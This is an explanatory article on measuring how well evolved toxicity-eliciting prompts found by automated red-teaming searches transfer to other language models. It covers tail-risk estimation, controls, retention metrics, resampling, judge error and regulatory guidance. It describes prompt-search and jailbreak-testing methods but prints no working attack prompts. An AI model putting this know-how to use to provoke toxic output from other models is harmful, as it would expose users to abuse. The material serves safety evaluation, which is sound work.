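| 10,000 | 0.046 | 3.07 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 2.05 | Forecast |

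The team has never seen a prompt that produces toxicity more than about 1 per cent of the time, but it would expect one prompt in 100,000 to do so at least 13 per cent of the time. In tests of dangerous chemical and biological instructions, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method uses only the ten highest probabilities in the sample, so a few unusual prompts can change the forecast.

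The forecasting method also assumes that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same source. Evolved prompts break this assumption because the search chose them for their scores. Jones and colleagues warn that optimisation can find behaviours "too rare to ever come up in practice", and can miss common ones if it searches in the wrong place. People who deliberately adapt their prompts to a model also break the assumption, so the forecasts apply better to ordinary users.

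For a single prompt, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of a harmful response with far fewer samples than usual. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful responses more often, sample from the copy, and then weight each response by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated probability = average of *h*(*y*) × (probability of *y* from the original ÷ probability of *y* from the altered copy)

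Here *h*(*y*) is 1 if the response *y* is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the original is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as 0.0002. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It needs access to the model's inner workings, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial chatbot.

Angell and colleagues' results also show that a prompt that can produce a bad response may do so only rarely. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that ToxSearch searched, gave harmful help on 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave harmful help at least once on 74 per cent. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of harmful help by several orders of magnitude.

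*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* comes closest to combining a search with a probability. In that paper, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) first define a random process that generates prompts. Their program keeps the prompts with the most severe responses and makes variations of them, much as an evolutionary search does. But it accepts variations according to rules that preserve the original probabilities, and it records what share of the prompts passes each threshold. If 10 per cent pass the first threshold, 10 per cent of the next group pass the second, and 30 per cent of the third group reach the target, the estimated probability of the target is

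0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003

EvoTox and ToxSearch keep no such account, so we can't convert their results into probabilities afterwards. Eshra and colleagues tested their program on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but measured excessively long responses, not toxic ones. They caution that their figures don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use, because the prompts come from an artificial process. To estimate the risk to users, a toxicity search of this kind would have to draw its prompts from a distribution that matches what people write.

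## How to measure transfer in a safety evaluation

When evolved prompts score lower on a new model, the search scores may have been lucky, the target model may be less toxic whatever the prompt, or the classifier may make different mistakes on the two models. None of the experiments on evolved toxicity prompts has separated these causes, but testers could do so with existing methods, in this order:

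1. Divide the seed prompts by topic and reserve some topics before the search begins.
2. Run the search several times, then freeze the evolved prompts and the settings.
3. Collect fresh scores for the evolved prompts on the source model.
4. Replay them on several target models, along with two sets of control prompts: the seeds, and rewrites of the seeds made without selection.
5. Re-run the search on each target model with the same budget.
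6. Score the responses with a classifier that the search never used, and have people rate a sample.
7. Report refusals separately from other responses.

### Topics and settings

To find out whether a weakness extends to new topics, testers have to keep some topics out of the search. In the soup example, they might start their searches from questions about food and films, and hold back questions about hotels and trains. They can then take an idea that worked, such as the critic who has never liked the subject, and write the same kind of prompt about hotels. They can also start new searches from the questions they held back, using the same settings.

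Splitting the seeds at random would make the test much weaker, because questions about soup would end up in both halves. MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide from an industry association that builds AI benchmarks, describes a practice test that uses a random half of the prompts and gives nearly the same result as the official test. That helps a developer prepare for the official test, but agreement between random halves doesn't show how a model will respond on a topic that neither half covers.

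The division has to come before any trial runs, because people adjust a search after seeing early results. Corbo and colleagues, for example, used preliminary searches to choose the number of generations and the discount threshold.

Freezing means saving the exact prompts, the rule that selected them, and every setting that could affect a score. In a joint exercise published by NIST, the US standards institute, three government AI safety institutes tested the same model and found that small differences in compression, temperature, length limits, scoring and other aspects of method could have a large effect on the results. Testers should also choose their main measure at this stage. Deciding which prompts count after seeing the target's responses brings selection bias back in.

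### Fresh scores and controls

Ten responses per prompt is a reasonable number for the fresh scores, and Angell and colleagues used the same number in their jailbreak experiments. Repeated sampling is needed even at temperature zero. Angell and colleagues cite earlier work in which two versions of GPT-4 still gave varying responses at that setting. The source and target models should answer each prompt the same number of times, and the comparison should exclude the search scores.

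The seeds show how toxic a model's responses are before anyone rewrites the questions. MLCommons uses a similar baseline in its jailbreak benchmark. Testers collect a model's responses first under ordinary conditions and then under attack, and the same automatic judge assesses both sets. MLCommons calls the fall in the share of acceptable responses the "resilience gap". A model that gives acceptable responses 80 per cent of the time normally and 60 per cent under attack has a gap of 20 percentage points. In the first version of the benchmark, 35 of 39 text models received lower grades under attack.

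Testers use the second control set to measure how much of the effect comes from evolution. With the same prompt generator and instructions, they produce as many rewrites as the search tried, each directly from a seed and without feedback from scores. They then draw a random sample the size of the evolved set. They can also score every rewrite once on the source model and keep the best by the search's own rule. This selection has as many chances as the search had to find a prompt that scored well by luck, so any remaining advantage of the evolved prompts comes from building on earlier results.

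### Raw retention and gain retained

Let *E* be the average fresh score of the evolved prompts and *C* the average for the controls. The simplest measure of transfer compares only the evolved prompts:

raw retention = *E* on the target ÷ *E* on the source

The second measure compares their advantage over the controls:

gain retained = (*E* − *C* on the target) ÷ (*E* − *C* on the source)

In this invented example, the controls are the seeds, and the evolved prompts had an average search score of 0.34.

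| | Source | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved prompts, fresh score | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Seeds | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Gain | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Retention by search score | – | 59% | 59% |
| Raw retention | – | 71% | 71% |
| Gain retained | – | 62.5% | 12.5% |

Dividing each target's score of 0.20 by the search score suggests that both kept 59 per cent of the toxicity. Dividing by the fresh score instead gives 71 per cent, because part of the fall was selection bias. Both calculations give the same result for A and B, so only a comparison with the seeds shows that most of the search's effect carried over to A and almost none to B.

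B can be unsafe even when the gain retained is low. Here, its responses to the evolved prompts are as toxic as A's, and its responses to the plain seed questions are considerably more toxic than A's. B's developer could have found this problem with an ordinary list of questions.

Suppose that the unselected rewrites average 0.22 on the source, 0.19 on A and 0.19 on B. On A, rewriting alone accounts for 0.09 of the 0.10 gain. The evolved prompts beat the unselected rewrites by 0.06 on the source but by only 0.01 on A, so 17 per cent of the advantage from selection carries over. In this example, the instruction to write provocative questions transfers well, but the benefit of selection is mostly specific to the source model.

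Raw retention and gain retained agree when the controls fall by the same proportion as the optimised prompts. That happened in the STARE experiment with pictures and text. The gain retained was 70 per cent on Qwen, 51 per cent on Gemini and 44 per cent on GPT-5.4, and raw retention was within two percentage points of each figure. The gain retained for ToxSearch is unknown because Shelar and Desell did not report the seeds' scores on the target models.

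Gain retained also has an advantage when the judge makes mistakes. MLCommons gives its jailbreak judge a "false safe" rate of 17.1 per cent and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7 per cent. If these are the shares of bad responses that it passes and of acceptable responses that it flags, then

measured failure rate = 0.297 + 0.532 × true failure rate

Suppose the true failure rates on the source are 40 per cent for evolved prompts and 10 per cent for seeds, and on the target 20 and 5 per cent. Raw retention and the gain retained are then both truly 50 per cent. With this judge, raw retention would measure 79 per cent, but the gain retained would still measure 50 per cent. Subtracting the seed rate removes the constant 0.297, and dividing one gain by the other cancels the factor of 0.532. This works only if the judge has the same error rates on both models, which testers have to check with human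 ratings.

The main weakness of gain retained is that it is unstable when its denominator, the gain on the source, is small. If the evolved prompts beat the seeds by only 0.02 on the source, a small change in either score can move the result from 50 to 200 per cent. Testers should therefore publish the gains along with the percentage, and should not calculate the percentage if the source gain could plausibly be zero.

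### Re-runs, judges and refusals

Re-running the search on the target shows whether a low gain retained comes from a robust model or from unsuitable prompts. Suppose a new search on Target B, from the same seeds and with the same budget, finds prompts with a fresh score of 0.30. Their gain over the seeds is 0.12, six times that of the old prompts. B is then nearly as easy to provoke as the source, though with different wording. If ten new searches all end near 0.20, B probably resists this kind of search. The comparison needs fresh scores for the new prompts too.

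All these comparisons should use responses scored by a classifier that wasn't used to choose the prompts. Testers need a new classifier anyway because of Perspective's closure, and they would do better to choose two, one to guide the search and another to judge the results. Scoring every response with both would also show how much the search exploited the first classifier's mistakes. If the gain on the source model is 0.16 by the first classifier and 0.05 by the second, on comparable scales, much of the original finding is suspect even before testers try another model.

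People should rate a random sample of responses from every model, with responses to evolved and control prompts mixed together and unlabelled. The AILuminate safety benchmark from MLCommons combines automatic and human judgment in a similar way. Several specialised language models assess the responses, and people rate a small percentage to check the models' accuracy (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILUMINATE*).

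Testers should report each model's refusal rate, the average toxicity score of its refusals and the average toxicity score of its other responses. A low overall average may come mainly from refusals, as it may well have for the Llama 3.2 models in the ToxSearch replay, and a user who gets past the refusals will see the more toxic answers.

Testers who compare the tone of answers between models should also report results for only the prompts that both models answered. Otherwise a model that refuses the most provocative questions will look politer than one that attempts them.

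### Why 437 prompts are not 437 tests

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a test from its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Testers often confuse the two. The second is more uncertain because a different selection of questions could have given a different result. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

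For evolved prompts, the wider population is the set of prompts that further searches would find. The 437 prompts in the ToxSearch replay came from ten searches. Within a search, one successful prompt can leave many descendants that share its subject and much of its wording. If the target model responds politely to that subject, they all score low.

Pollsters have the same difficulty when they interview 44 people in each of ten villages. Neighbours tend to have similar opinions, so 440 interviews provide less information than 440 people chosen from the whole country. The usual approximation is

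effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number per search and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two prompts from the same search. With 437 prompts and ten searches of equal size, *m* is 43.7. The last column assumes that individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, which is typical of the ToxSearch targets.

| Correlation within a search, ρ | Effective number of prompts | Standard error of the average |
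|---|---|---|
| 0 | 437 | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | 139 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 0.011 |
| 0.2 | 46 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.032 |

Shelar and Desell do not report ρ, but a correlation of 0.1 would make the 437 prompts equivalent to only 83 independent ones. This may affect comparisons between two targets less, because both models receive the same prompts, and a search that produces unusually strong prompts would tend to raise both averages.

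Testers can allow for this dependence by resampling whole searches:

1. Draw ten searches at random from the ten, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the prompts from the searches drawn, with their scores on the source and the target, and the matching controls.
3. Calculate the gain retained.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

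Resampling single prompts instead of whole searches would give a range that is far too narrow. Suppose ten searches have gains on Target A of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18, which average 0.10. The standard error of this average is 0.016, and the usual 95 per cent interval for ten observations runs from 0.063 to 0.137. If the source gain is exactly 0.16, the gain retained is between 39 and 86 per cent. Treating the 437 prompts as independent would give 57 to 68 per cent.

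Resampling also tends to understate the uncertainty when there are only ten searches. Collecting more responses per prompt would not help much, because it would reduce the noise in each prompt's score but not the differences between searches.

The right unit to resample depends on the program. Each EvoTox search produces a single lineage, so 100 searches provide roughly 100 independent units. In ToxSearch, operators that draw on several prompts soon merge the lineages, so only whole searches are separate enough to resample. Even those searches share their seeds, so resampling them cannot show how much the results would vary with other seeds.

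NIST recommends considering a statistical model that separately estimates how much scores vary between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. Testers could add a term for the search that produced each prompt. Such models can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about the data.

### Averages, tails and repeated attempts

Three invented models can have the same average score and need quite different responses from their developers.

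| Model | Scores | Average | Responses above 0.5 | Prompts with at least one response above 0.5 in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Always 0.20 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| Q | Every prompt has a 5% chance of 0.77 and otherwise scores 0.17 | 0.20 | 5% | 40% |
| R | One prompt in 20 always scores 0.77 and the rest always score 0.17 | 0.20 | 5% | 5% |

The average is the best measure for tracking a model across versions or deciding whether an old library of prompts is still worth using. It uses every response, so it is less noisy than the other measures. But a developer who looked only at averages would treat P, Q and R as equally toxic.

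The share of responses above a threshold is more useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a company usually wants to know how often a response is bad enough to matter. Testers also need this share for each kind of prompt to estimate how much toxicity users would encounter. Measuring rare failures takes many responses, though. At a true rate of 0.1 per cent, ten responses to each of 437 prompts would contain only about four failures.

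The best-of-ten result matters when users can regenerate an answer. Two in five prompts will get an insult from Q within ten attempts. On R, someone who wants an insult would do better to change the prompt than to retry it. To fix the problem, R's developer can concentrate on a small group of prompts, while Q's developer has to deal with a fault that any prompt may trigger. Best-of-ten results are comparable only if every model gets ten attempts.

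### What official guidance covers

The closest official equivalent to this protocol is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it promise evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. These are three of the four aims that Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed for evaluations under the EU's AI Act.

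The chapter defines internal validity as results that are as accurate as possible within the test. Companies can support it with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, test data kept out of training, and human raters who work blind or whose agreement the company reports. Fresh scores, controls and resampled searches all support internal validity.

External validity means that the results represent how the model behaves outside the test. A company can support it by varying the test conditions and documenting how they differ from real use. For evolved prompts, that would mean disclosing, for example, that every test opened a new chat with a single question or that the model ran without a product's filters. The requirement covers only the tested model, so a company could meet it without replaying the prompts on other models.

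Reproducibility means that another team can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The frozen prompts and settings make this possible, but only while the classifier remains available.

The code is voluntary, and the experts who led the drafting of the chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models. The chapter names four risks that these companies must always consider: chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Toxicity is not one of the four, but the chapter gives hateful content as an example of other risks to consider. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, which the Commission could enforce from 2 August 2026.

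The signatories also agree to lighter tests during development, which need not meet the full standard. Replaying an old prompt library after each update would work well as one of these tests, because it is quick and can prompt a closer look.

In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide in January 2026 on choosing fixed, automatic benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* introduced a second draft, which describes how organisations can design assessments of an AI system's real-world impact.

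Neither draft is a protocol for evolved prompts. The most recent international document is a best-practice guide to automated evaluations from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that evaluate AI. It explicitly excludes adversarial testing, which covers evolved prompts, and the interpretation of results. Testers can borrow principles from all this guidance, but they have to choose their own controls and decide what counts as transfer.

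A further safeguard, which MLCommons uses, is to grade models on prompts their developers have not seen. Its suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test required, and MLCommons divided them into a public practice set and a hidden official set. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 prompts per language in each set.

Keeping the test prompts secret prevents a developer from training a model to handle those exact prompts, but an evolved library will still be biased against its source model.

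### What the protocol would cost

Suppose testers replay the ToxSearch prompts on four target models and the source model. They have 437 evolved prompts, 100 seeds and 437 unselected rewrites. Collecting ten responses to each prompt from each of the five models produces 48,700 responses. At ten seconds per response, that takes between five and six days on one machine.

Replaying fewer prompts from each search would save most of this time. Testing 100 evolved prompts, ten from each of the ten searches, along with 100 seeds and 100 rewrites requires 15,000 responses, or about 42 hours. If results for prompts from the same search have a correlation of 0.2, cutting the evolved prompts from 437 to 100 reduces their effective number only from 46 to 36. Using the saved time to run more searches would improve the estimate far more than replaying all 437 prompts.

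When searches are long, re-running them takes the most time. At 13 hours per search, ten ToxSearch searches on each of four targets would take about 22 days on one machine, although several machines could share the work. A hundred EvoTox searches on each target would take less than three days. The human rating study can be comparatively small. If each of five models gives 30 responses to evolved prompts and 30 to seed prompts, and three people rate each response, the total is 900 ratings, the same number as in the EvoTox expert study.

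A team that can't run the whole protocol should start with the fresh source scores and the seeds. For the original ToxSearch replay, this means collecting one new response from the source model to each evolved prompt and one response from each of the seven models to each seed. These 1,137 additional responses would take a little over three hours to collect and would give a first estimate of the gain retained on all six targets.

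### Objections to the protocol

None of the seven steps requires information about what users write, so they also apply to a search for the worst case, which some testers will say was never supposed to represent users. A claim about the worst case still needs fresh scores to distinguish a prompt that produced one bad response in a thousand attempts from one that produces them half the time. Testers need data on how common such prompts are only if they also make a claim about harm to ordinary users.

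The EU code requires signatories to test a model with as much skill as the people who would misuse it, which calls for a determined search. They must also test it under the conditions in which they expect people to use it.

Each update to a product is in effect a new target model. Transfer between models therefore matters even to a developer with a single product if they can't do a full re-run after every update.

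Outsiders cannot reproduce a result if the prompts are kept secret. Shelar and Desell left the prompts out of their public code but offer them to researchers under controlled access. The EU code also allows companies to demonstrate reproducibility by giving data and code securely to the Commission's AI Office. Both arrangements let someone check the work, though fewer people than open publication would.

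Hidden prompts also become less useful over time. Testers have to send them to a commercial model to evaluate it, and the developer may then store them and train on them. Signatories of the EU code agree not to store or analyse inputs from outside evaluators' tests without permission, but this applies only to companies and evaluations within the code's scope. Even if the prompts stay secret, they become less useful as new models learn to handle the subjects and styles that older ones failed on.

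Testers can slow the first kind of ageing by dividing the hidden set into batches and retiring each batch after use. They can compare results across batches by running the same saved copy of an open model on each one. If that model scores 0.20 on the old batch and 0.26 on the new one, the new batch is harder, so a commercial model whose score rises from 0.18 to 0.21 has not necessarily become more toxic. MLCommons already uses open models of up to 15 billion parameters as reference points for its grades.

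New batches from searches on the same old source model don't solve the second kind of ageing. Testers also have to run searches on recent models and mix the resulting prompts, so that no single model supplies most of the collection.
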